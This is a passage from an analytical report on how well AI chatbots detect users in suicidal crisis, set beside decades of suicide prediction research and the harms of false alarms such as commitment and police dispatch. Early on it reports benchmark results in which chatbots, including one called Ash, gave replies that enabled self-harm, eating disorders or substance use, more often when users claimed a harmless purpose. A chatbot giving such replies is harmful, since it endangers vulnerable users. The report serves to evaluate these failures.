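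The results also suggest that the safety classifier would not have been enough on its own. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, the classifier missed at least 80 of about 200, or 40%. The chatbot provided resources in 77 of those 80. Because the 1% is uncertain, the share the classifier missed could be as low as 18%.

### Ash's benchmark score and its deployment rate

The same study reports a much higher failure rate for Ash on a test from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers ran 30 prompts 100 times each, covering suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. Ash gave a harmful reply 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Ash's rate on this test is about 400 times its rate of 0.015% in deployment, but the two rates measure different things.

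| | Benchmark | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Replies to prompts likely to draw out harmful content | All sampled conversations, most with no sign of risk |
| Failure | Enabling or normalizing harmful behavior | No crisis resources for a user at risk |
| System tested | The chatbot model alone | The chatbot and the safety classifier |
| Topics | Suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, substance use | Suicide and self-harm |

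A reply that gave dangerous information along with a helpline number would fail the benchmark but pass the audit. A kind, harmless reply with no helpline would do the reverse. We therefore can't convert the benchmark's rate into the audit's, or the audit's into the benchmark's, even if we know how common each kind of conversation is.

Most of the benchmark failures involved eating disorders and substance use. On suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rate was 0.4%, but it rose to 10% when a follow-up message claimed a harmless purpose. The closeness of the 0.4% to the audit's 0.38% is a coincidence and doesn't show that the benchmark predicts results in deployment.

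### When clinicians disagree

All of these corrections and audits rely on human labels being correct. That is a fairly safe assumption when people are judging whether someone is at risk, at least when the signs are clear. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed. Judging whether a reply is good enough is much harder, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies.

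In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thinking. The percentage may be low partly because many of the replies were similarly good.

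Much of the disagreement was consistent, however. When rating how clear replies were about the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 out of 5, mainly because they didn't explicitly say the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy, and gave scores of 3 to 5. If a score of 2 or below counted as a failure, the first psychiatrist would fail at least 92% of the replies and the second would fail none. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

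More training may only partly reduce disagreement among graders. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots on conversations with teenagers, clinicians still disagreed after two calibration sessions and concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. The disagreements can also be large. In the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, 27.5% of all disagreements were between the best and worst ratings.

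Because human raters disagree with each other, an AI grader's agreement with them is limited evidence that it is accurate. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were. The AI grader's ratings correlated at 0.49 with an individual clinician's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The grader may therefore be about as good as one more clinician, but neither correlation is high enough to support a failure rate precise to a few turns per 100,000.

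Human errors, like a grader's, can outnumber the real failures in a count. If reviewers wrongly marked 1 acceptable reply in 1,000 as a failure, a human count of 100,000 turns would include about 100 false failures alongside 5 real ones. A developer can reduce these errors by having several clinicians independently check every reply that the first reviewer marks. These checks won't resolve disagreements about what a good reply is, and Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such differences between experts instead of averaging them. A developer could do this by publishing the failure rate under each clinician's standard, which would show whether an improvement holds for both strict and lenient raters.

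## What suicide prediction research found

Clinicians have long wanted to know which patients will die by suicide so that they can give those patients more care. Researchers have built questionnaires, rating scales and machine learning models to predict this. As in crisis detection, false alarms far outnumber true cases, but prediction studies, unlike chatbot studies, have a record of what later happened to people.

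### Pokorny's test

In *Suicide Risk Assessment*, Carter and Spittal (2018) trace the doubts about prediction to a 1954 paper by Rosen. The best-known version of the argument is from Alex Pokorny, who in 1983 imagined a nearly perfect test, with 99% sensitivity and specificity, for patients with a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000.

| Per 100,000 patients | Die by suicide | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
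| Test positive | 495 | 995 | 1,490 |
| Test negative | 5 | 98,505 | 98,510 |

The PPV is 495/1,490, or 33%, so two out of three flagged patients would not have died by suicide. Carter and Spittal call this an absolute ceiling that low prevalence puts on PPV, but it is the ceiling only for a test with about 99% specificity. At 99.9%, the PPV would be 83%. Good prediction of a rare outcome is therefore possible in principle, but it would require a specificity that no real instrument comes near at a useful sensitivity.

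In a real study, Pokorny followed 4,800 men after their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston. A combination of risk factors put 803 of them in a high-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 30 of the 803 (3.7%) died by suicide within five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%). The sensitivity was therefore 45% and the specificity 84%. Overall, 1.4% of the men died by suicide, nearly three times the base rate in the imaginary example. Yet the PPV, 3.7%, was only a ninth as high as in that example.

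Pokorny could have accepted missing half of the suicides but worried more about the false positives, because identifying half of the suicides meant labeling up to a quarter of all patients as future suicides.

Later studies that followed patients forward in time had similar trouble. In one study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders, none of the 46 who died by suicide had been in the high-risk group. A much larger study of US soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals used detailed Army records and machine learning. Its high-risk group, 5% of the sample, accounted for just over half of the suicides in the following year, but only 1.3% of that group died by suicide.

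### Fifty years of reviews

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that sorted patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups and followed them for about five years on average. The studies covered 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Of the patients labeled high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide (the PPV), compared with 0.9% of those in the lower-risk groups. Of all the patients who died by suicide, 56% had been labeled high-risk.

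The odds of suicide were 4.8 times as high in the high-risk groups as in the lower-risk groups, and studies published since 2000 were no better at predicting suicide than older ones. Results varied so much between studies that Large and colleagues warn against generalizing from the average. They also found signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished, and allowing for those would lower the 4.8 to about 3.2.

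Franklin and colleagues' 2017 review covered 50 years of research on individual risk factors, with 3,428 estimates from 365 studies. According to Carter and Spittal, the review found that prediction was only slightly better than chance, that no category of risk factor did much better, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years.

A factor can greatly increase the risk of suicide and still be a poor predictor of it. Carter and Spittal cite a review of 81 studies in which 1.4% of psychiatric patients with suicidal thoughts died by suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those without. Suicidal thoughts more than tripled the risk, but predicting that a patient who had them would die by suicide within a year would have been wrong more than 98% of the time.

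Carter and colleagues' 2017 review of risk scales also found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide. For repeated self-harm, which is much more common, the PPV was 26% overall and 16% in the higher-quality studies. In another review, clinicians using their own judgment did no better, identifying 31% of the patients who later returned to hospital after harming themselves, with a PPV of 22%.

Clinicians may overrate their predictions because they rarely see one proved wrong. Of 1,000 patients treated in hospital for self-harm, about 17 die by suicide within a year. A clinician who called all of them low risk would be right about 98% of the time.

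Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 statistical models in 2019. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, they found that overall accuracy was good for most models, at 0.80 or higher, but most had a PPV of 1% or less. A model can have both because common measures of overall accuracy don't account for how rare the outcome is. One such measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later dies by suicide than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC always compares one patient from each group, but a clinic may have thousands of patients who don't die by suicide for each one who does.

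*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) covered 102 models, 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. The pooled sensitivity was 44%, and the positive predictive value (PPV) in cohort studies was 2.8%. Machine learning models had higher odds ratios than clinical judgment (11.6 against 4.7), but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, and Corke and colleagues concluded that machine learning had not been proven superior. They also excluded tests of finished models on new data, so these results are probably optimistic.

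Spittal and colleagues published the most recent large review of machine learning models in PLOS Medicine in September 2025. It covers 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models caught 45% of suicides with a PPV of 6%, and 46% of hospital-treated self-harm with a PPV of 17%. They judged only three studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the models predict no better than traditional scales and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

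The comparison with traditional scales is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Among patients flagged by the machine learning models, the odds of suicide were about 10 times the odds among all patients studied. The same calculation for the older methods in Large and colleagues' review gives about 2.7. But many of the machine learning studies flagged only the top 5% of scores, and a stricter cutoff raises this ratio for almost any model. Many also covered general patients, among whom people at risk are easier to identify than on a psychiatric ward. A fair test would run both methods on the same patients with the same cutoff.

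### Why the PPVs differ

Reviews of the same subject report PPVs of 5.5%, 2.8% and under 1%, but these figures don't necessarily conflict. The multiplier in the last paragraph is the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of the outcome before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a model with a ratio of 10, about the best they found on average, would achieve over one year in different groups.

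| Outcome and group | Base rate in one year | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Suicide, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 17% |
| Self-harm, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

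The PPV rises more than 600-fold from the first row to the last, although the model is equally good in every row.

A shorter follow-up lowers the PPV too. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the PPV would be 41% over the year but about 18% over the four weeks. This is a problem for clinicians, who mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks.

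REACH VET, a program at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Every month, a statistical model scores all VA patients and flags the top 0.1%. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk recreated the scores for five months of 2018 in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025). The model flagged about 6,300 patients a month out of 6.3 million. Within 30 days, 0.054% of the flagged patients died by suicide, and 5.2% attempted suicide or died by it. The positive predictive value (PPV) was nearly 100 times higher when attempts were counted, though the model and patients were the same.

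About 180 VA patients died by suicide each month, so a model that flagged 6,300 people would have had a PPV of only 2.8% even if it flagged everyone who died. The actual model missed 98.1% of the deaths, even though the patients it flagged died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients.

Results also depend on study design. Case-control studies compare patients who harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who didn't. Machine learning models caught 82% of self-harm in these studies, compared with 46% in studies of whole groups of patients. PPVs from case-control studies can be even more misleading. In one study in Spittal and colleagues' review, which compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, the model had a PPV of 84%, but 45% of the sample had attempted suicide. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the same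 model would have a PPV of about 12%.

### The case for using the predictions anyway

*Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models* (Simon, Shortreed and Coley, 2019) is a letter to JAMA Psychiatry replying to Belsher's review. All three worked at a Kaiser Permanente research institute, and Simon had already published a suicide prediction model. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides in the following 90 days. The PPV was 0.3%. A health system could see this as a way to reach nearly half of the people who will die by contacting one patient in 20, but a clinician with one flagged patient would see a 99.7% chance that the patient won't die by suicide in the next three months.

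Kessler and colleagues, in *Suicide prediction models* (2019), examined the claim that suicide prediction tools have no clinical value. They conceded that existing tools were suboptimal and left open whether anyone could improve them.

The most concrete reply to critics is a cost calculation in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) asked how accurate a model must be for acting on its flags to be worth the money. They simulated US primary care patients and two kinds of help, and counted a program as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

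| | Safety planning and follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioral therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

A PPV this low can still be enough to justify follow-up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model flags 10,000 people, of whom 80 (0.8%) would attempt suicide within a year without follow-up and 9,920 would not. Follow-up would prevent about 14 attempts, including about one that would have been fatal. Assessing and following up with everyone flagged would cost about $1.7 million, which is within the range that US health care often pays to save a life.

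By contrast, Carter and Spittal cite a rule of thumb that the PPV should exceed 80% before clinicians use a flag to allocate an intervention, although they accept less for cheap and harmless interventions. The hundredfold gap between 80% and 0.8% depends on whether the flag leads to a stay in a psychiatric hospital or a few phone calls, and has little to do with how well the models perform.

Ross and colleagues' result depends on several generous assumptions. They assume that the help reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone the model flags. They also assume that 99.4% of people accept follow-up, a figure from a trial with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. People who get an unexpected call because an algorithm flagged them may be less willing to accept. The listed inputs do not include any harm to people flagged by mistake.

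A program can be cost-effective and still have only a small effect on the suicide rate. With a model that identifies 25% of cases at 95% specificity, follow-up calls would lower the rate in this population from 15.3 to 14.8 suicides per 100,000 people a year, and therapy would lower it to about 13.7.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a model should give each patient a probability, as heart disease calculators do, and let clinicians choose a cutoff to suit the situation. They think critics focus too much on PPV, which changes with the cutoff, and too little on calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 2% of the patients given a 2% risk go on to have the outcome. One of their examples is OxSATS, which Fazel helped develop. It estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm and was well calibrated when tested on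 new patients.

These are good reasons not to reject a model for its PPV alone. But a well-calibrated model may give nearly everyone a low probability, and a clinician must then decide what to do about a risk of 1% or 2%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also acknowledge that they knew of no prospective study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

Their later review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), supports critics on the quality of the research. Of the 167 models they found, researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients. Every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. For a quarter of the models, developers had artificially balanced the numbers of cases and non-cases, which inflates the predicted risks, and they corrected the inflation in only one. Still, five models performed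 well on new patients, which Seyedsalehi and colleagues take as evidence that useful prediction is possible.

### What happened when hospitals used the models

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a suicide risk model on live hospital records before showing clinicians its scores. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 77,973 patients. In the highest-scoring group, one suicide attempt followed within 30 days for every 271 flags, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.4%. For suicidal thoughts, the rate was one in 23, or 4%.

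The model's AUC for suicide attempts was 0.90 in development, 0.80 across all the live records, and 0.54 in the psychiatric setting, which is barely better than guessing. The psychiatric result may be so low because nearly everyone in that setting has the risk factors the model uses. The model's probabilities were also too inaccurate to use until the researchers recalibrated them with five months of local data.

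Walsh and colleagues call one attempt per 271 flags feasible and compare it with cholesterol screening, which required testing 418 people to prevent one cardiac death. But the 271 is the number flagged for each attempt that occurred, not for each attempt prevented. If follow-up prevented 17% of attempts, as Ross and colleagues assume, Vanderbilt would have to follow up about 1,600 flags to prevent one attempt in those 30 days.

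A randomized trial followed in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, where staff didn't routinely ask about suicide. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing clinicians that a patient had a high score. With a pop-up alert, clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of 289 visits. With an icon they could ignore, they did so in 4% of 307 visits. Clinicians documented far fewer assessments than they had chosen to do, but the pop-up still led to documented assessments in 22% of visits, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

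The trial shows that an alert can change what clinicians do. It couldn't show whether this helped patients, because the researchers found no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group during the next 30 days. The earlier validation suggests there would be two or three attempts, so finding none could be luck. But the patients' scores averaged about 3.4%, which would have meant about 20 attempts if the scores were accurate, and that gap is too large to be chance. Some events may have gone unrecorded, but the scores probably greatly overstated the risk in these clinics.

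The VA program has run on a much larger scale since 2017. When the model flags a patient, clinicians review the treatment plan and contact the patient to offer more care. Patients often enter the highest-risk group at a particularly bad time and would improve somewhat anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) accounted for this regression to the mean in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* by comparing flagged patients with patients just below the cutoff, and both groups with similar patients from before the program.

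| Fall in the share of patients with a documented attempt, six months before to six months after | During the program | Before the program |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of risk | 10 points | 7 points |
| Next 0.2% | 4 points | 3 points |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the program's effect would have appeared to be the full 10 points. Accounting for the changes in the other groups reduces the estimate to (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 points. McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and report that the program reduced the probability of a documented attempt by 5%. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans. The results are encouraging, but the program wasn't randomized, and the groups' trends already differed somewhat before patients were flagged.

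No study has found that REACH VET affects deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at two years, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, over five times as many observations as they had. The program may prevent some deaths, but even one of the largest health systems in the United States doesn't yet have enough data to show whether it does.

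### The British guideline

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, advised clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in people who have harmed themselves. According to Spittal and colleagues, NICE instead recommends that a mental health professional talk with each patient, work out with them why they harmed themselves and what they need, and make sure they are offered that care. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind the advice against prediction models included only two studies. The reviews above are much larger, and most of their authors would reach a similar conclusion about existing tools.

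The distinction is less clear in practice. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* points out that the English guideline still expects clinicians to write a "risk formulation", which uses much the same information as the tools.

Nielssen and colleagues give the best argument for dropping risk categories, which is that they shouldn't decide who gets help. It is hard to justify giving a harmful or restrictive intervention to a high-risk group in which nearly everyone would have survived without it. If the intervention is harmless and effective, withholding it from the lower-risk group is also hard to justify, because about half of the suicides occur there.

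The argument is weaker when help is scarce. The NICE advice covers people treated in hospital for self-harm, and a hospital can reasonably aim to offer all of them a full assessment. About 16% will harm themselves again within a year, so most would be reasonable candidates for help. Ross and colleagues' calculation covers primary care patients, and no health system could offer a course of therapy to all of them. So NICE may be right about hospital patients who have self-harmed, and Ross and colleagues may be right about primary care.

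### What carries over to chatbots

The same formula applies to a chatbot's crisis detector as to Pokorny's test, but the detector has an advantage because the signs of a crisis are often stated in the message. Verily's crisis filter, described in the previous section, had a likelihood ratio of about 127 on the company's own test messages, compared with about 10 for machine learning models that predict suicide. On the harder public dataset, the filter's ratio was only about 7. Recognizing a crisis is therefore much easier than predicting a death when the signs are clear, but it can be just as hard when they aren't. At either ratio, most flags in ordinary traffic would probably be false alarms.

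The very low PPVs for death shouldn't count against a crisis detector, because someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die needs a good reply whether or not they ever make an attempt. But correctly detecting suicidal thoughts does little to identify who will act on them. Even among emergency patients who already had suicidal thoughts, Vanderbilt's risk model predicted attempts with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.65, according to *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients*. Adding details about patients' lives from clinicians' notes raised this to about 0.68 to 0.73. A long chatbot conversation might provide more useful information than hospital records, but none of the studies described here tested that. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent therefore indicates how many people may need help,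 but it doesn't predict how many will attempt suicide.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a user is safe. Pokorny thought missed cases were inevitable, because some patients hide their plans and others' circumstances change. A detector that recognized every stated suicidal thought would still miss these people.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of people. Psychiatric News (2021) reports research suggesting that suicide prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, partly because unequal access to care leaves gaps in their health records. In a later study included in Spittal and colleagues' review, a model tested in an American Indian health service had a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so a flag hardly changed the odds. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, the highest scores had a higher PPV for Black patients than for white patients.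 A chatbot's detector relies on what people say rather than on health records, but how people express distress varies with age, language and culture. Its average accuracy across all users could therefore hide very poor accuracy for one group.

Developers could copy Vanderbilt's practice of running a model silently on live data before anyone acts on its flags. The VA's follow-up would be harder to copy, because the VA can match its patients to death records, while a chatbot company usually doesn't know what happened to a user who stopped writing. The company could show that its model replies better or that more users see a helpline number. To show that fewer users died, it would need outcome data it doesn't have and probably more people in crisis than the VA could study.

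## Harms of flagging people who are not in danger

The harm of flagging someone by mistake depends mostly on what happens next. The primary care cost calculation in the previous section included the cost of contacting people whom a model had flagged by mistake, but not any harm to them. That omission may not matter much for a phone call. But a flag can also lead to a police visit or a psychiatric hospital, and a chatbot that mistakenly responds as though someone is in crisis can spoil a conversation that was helping them.

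### Involuntary hospitalization

Physicians in the United States commit people to psychiatric hospitals about 1.2 million times a year. Researchers can learn little about whether commitment helps by comparing these patients with the ones physicians release, because physicians tend to commit the patients who seem most ill. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by using chance variation in scheduling.

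In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, relatives, police officers and others can have a person brought to an emergency department. A physician there decides whether the person is dangerous because of mental illness, and can order a stay of up to five days. The next free physician takes the most urgent case, so which physician a person sees is largely random. Physicians near the low end of the range commit 64% of the people they evaluate, and those near the high end commit 93%.

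The researchers scored each physician's strictness relative to colleagues on comparable shifts at the same hospital, then compared outcomes for the patients of stricter and more lenient physicians. A 10-point rise in strictness raised the chance of commitment by 8.3 percentage points and the chance of death by suicide or overdose by about 0.08 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of commitment itself, an increase of about 1 percentage point in the chance of such a death.

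| Within three months of evaluation | If released | If committed | Increase in percentage points (approximate 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

At face value, committing 100 of these people leads to one additional death within three months. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the first outcome includes accidental overdoses, so the near doubling doesn't necessarily mean that suicides doubled.

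The estimates come from 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, but they apply only to "judgment calls", the roughly 43% whom some physicians would commit and others would release. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. Allegheny's physicians also commit 78% of the people they see, an unusually high share, possibly in part because of a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. In a county that commits fewer people, the patients who are judgment calls might be sicker and might benefit from hospitalization.

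Lost work and housing may explain some of the harm. Commitment lowered earnings by $1,128 in the following quarter and increased homeless shelter use among people who hadn't stayed in a shelter during the previous year. But lost pay can't be the whole explanation, because deaths also rose among people held for five days or less, who had no clear loss of earnings.

The main published critique is *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, by deBoer, a writer who has been a psychiatric inpatient. One objection is that the committed patients were sicker to begin with. They were, and among patients with available medical records, 45% of those committed had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. But the study compares patients of strict physicians with patients of lenient ones, rather than committed patients with released ones. Patients'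 recorded traits predicted whether they were committed but not how strict their physician was, as one would expect if patients were assigned to physicians almost at random.

A harder objection to answer is that physicians may affect patients in ways other than by committing them. Emanuel and colleagues point out that a different team treats patients once they reach the ward. This addresses the objection in part for committed patients, but the emergency physician still talks to those who go home. If lenient physicians are also better at making a plan with the people they release, some of the apparent harm of commitment is actually the benefit of that planning.

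deBoer also objects that the outcomes are rare. About 1% of the people in the study died by suicide or overdose within three months, or something like 170 people. Pim Welle, one of the researchers, replied in an interview with Aftab, *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, that with too small a sample the results wouldn't have been statistically significant. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that there was some harm, but a weaker defense of its size, because estimates that reach significance on few events tend to be too large. The study is strong evidence against assuming that commitment is safe in doubtful cases, and much weaker evidence that it doubles the risk of death.

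The effect of being evaluated by a physician and sent home may be more relevant to people whom a chatbot flags by mistake. The researchers also tested the effect of evaluation, using differences among the officials who approve requests for evaluations, some of whom approve 73% of requests and others 95%. Being evaluated had no statistically significant effect on deaths or violent charges, but the estimates were very imprecise and leaned toward harm.

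### Suicide after discharge

The suicide rate is very high just after people leave a psychiatric hospital. In Finland, *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* found an annualized rate of 6,062 per 100,000 in the first few days, falling to 1,545 in the second and third months and 478 in the second year. Because the first rate is annualized from only a few days, it amounts to about one death per 2,000 patients in that period.

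Hospitals admit the people at greatest risk, so these rates alone don't show that hospitals cause suicides, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of it. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) gives the admission of high-risk patients as a likely explanation for much of the excess, but leaves open that coercion, stigma and separation from friends add to it. The rates fall steeply over time, which could mean that the harm of a hospital stay wears off, or that people enter hospital in the worst weeks of their illness and the survivors gradually recover.

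Few randomized trials have tested admission itself, according to *Beyond risk*, a 2025 article on hospitalizing suicidal people. The largest comparison here is an observational study, *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024), which covered 196,610 visits by veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had recently attempted suicide. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' records, 11.9% of those admitted and 12.0% of those not admitted attempted suicide within a year.

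That average covers large differences between patients. For patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower. For most patients who had only suicidal thoughts, or who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier, it made no clear difference. Admission appeared to lower the risk for 28% of patients and raise it for 24%.

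Most people a chatbot flags have expressed suicidal thoughts but haven't just attempted suicide, so the veterans' results give little reason to expect that a hospital stay would help them. People flagged over a joke or a short story have even less to gain from a stay and could still lose a week's pay.

### Police visits and dispatch without consent

Crisis hotlines have the best figures on how often a conversation leads to emergency services being sent. CBS News reports that Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the US suicide and crisis hotline 988, counted dispatches in around 2% of nearly 2 million calls, or about 40,000. Among callers whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk, a quarter agreed to the dispatch and another quarter had one without their consent. If the same even split applies to all the dispatches, about 20,000 were involuntary.

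These figures are incomplete because they cover only the call centers that reported data. Vibrant Emotional Health's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) also says that studies have found different rates of contacting emergency services. Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people that opposes involuntary interventions, says in *The Problem With 988* (2024) that its attempts to get data from 988's administrators largely failed. Dispatch counts also don't show how many callers were in danger or what happened after the police or an ambulance arrived.

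Even a 2% dispatch rate would mean 24,000 visits a week worldwide if applied to the 1.2 million weekly users in OpenAI's 2025 estimate. A hotline counselor has usually talked with the caller about their safety before sending anyone, whereas a classifier only processes what the user typed.

Police killings are the best documented harm. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counted at least 1,314 people killed by US police that year. According to Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), at least 116 of them, or about 9%, died after officers responded to reports of erratic behavior or a mental health crisis. The ACLU of Maryland counted 143 deaths in police encounters in the state from 2015 to 2023. In 24 of them, someone had called 911 to get help for the person who died.

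Nonfatal force is far more common than fatal force. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) found that from 2016 to 2022, San Diego police killed eight people in crisis and used less-than-lethal force on more than 1,500 after mental health calls. In Chicago, a larger city, the less-than-lethal count was just over 150 in four years. The departments record force differently, which may explain much of the gap, since Chicago's count includes handcuffing.

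We can't calculate the risk per visit from these counts without knowing how many visits ended peacefully. Many of the calls also concerned people behaving erratically in front of others, and officers may respond differently to someone sitting at home with a phone. We therefore can't estimate how many people a given number of mistaken dispatches would injure, but we know that the worst outcome is death, which the dispatch is meant to prevent.

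### Deterred disclosure

People who expect to be reported to the police or admitted to hospital may decide not to mention suicidal thoughts. The UN's special rapporteur on health argued in 2017 that treatment without consent has made many people afraid to seek help from mental health services. A study that Emanuel and colleagues cite found that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. But people who feel coerced may also be more ill or have less support, so the study doesn't establish that coercion caused the higher risk.

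The Allegheny data give only limited support to the idea that commitment drives people away from care. Patients used outpatient services slightly more after commitment, though the difference wasn't significant. Welle told Aftab that refills of antipsychotic medication seemed to fall considerably, but the sample was too small to be sure. Neither result shows whether people still tell anyone that they are suicidal. RAND found that 63% of young people who asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. They may have feared the consequences, but they may instead have been embarrassed or thought the matter too minor to mention.

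If deterrence is real, a detector's test scores won't measure it. Suppose that 600 users tell a chatbot they have suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 80% of them, or 480 people. The company then announces that it may contact the police, and a quarter of the 600 stop mentioning their thoughts. The detector still catches 80% of the remaining 450, but that is only 360 people. Even if the company raises the detector's sensitivity to 90%, it catches only 405.

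The detector would look better than before on a fixed set of test messages. In production traffic, the share of users showing signs of suicidal thinking would fall, and the company could mistake this for an improvement in its users' mental health.

### Alert fatigue and school monitoring

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong. In the Vanderbilt trial described in the previous section, clinicians assessed far fewer patients when they could ignore the warning. They may have been right to ignore most of the warnings, so this doesn't prove alert fatigue. But a clinician who learns to ignore warnings is likely to ignore the rare correct one too.

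For this reason, a more sensitive detector can help fewer people. The example below assumes a million messages, 500 of them from people in crisis, with a person reviewing every flag. The first detector is as accurate as Verily's filter was on its own test messages. The second detector and the reviewers' error rates are invented.

| | More sensitive detector | More specific detector |
|---|---|---|
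| Sensitivity and specificity | 99.0%, 99.2% | 90%, 99.9% |
| Crisis messages flagged | 495 | 450 |
| False alarms | about 8,000 | about 1,000 |
| True cases that the reviewer wrongly dismisses | 20% | 5% |
| Crisis messages that lead to help | 396 | 428 |

To test whether reviewers become this much less careful, a developer can mix known crisis messages into the queue and count how many the reviewers dismiss.

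Schools that use software to scan students' accounts for signs of self-harm face the same problem. Suppose a district has 10,000 students who each write 20 messages or documents a day, and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them. It would raise 20 false alarms a day, or 3,600 over a 180-day school year. If the false alarms were spread randomly among students, about 30% of students would be wrongly flagged at least once that year.

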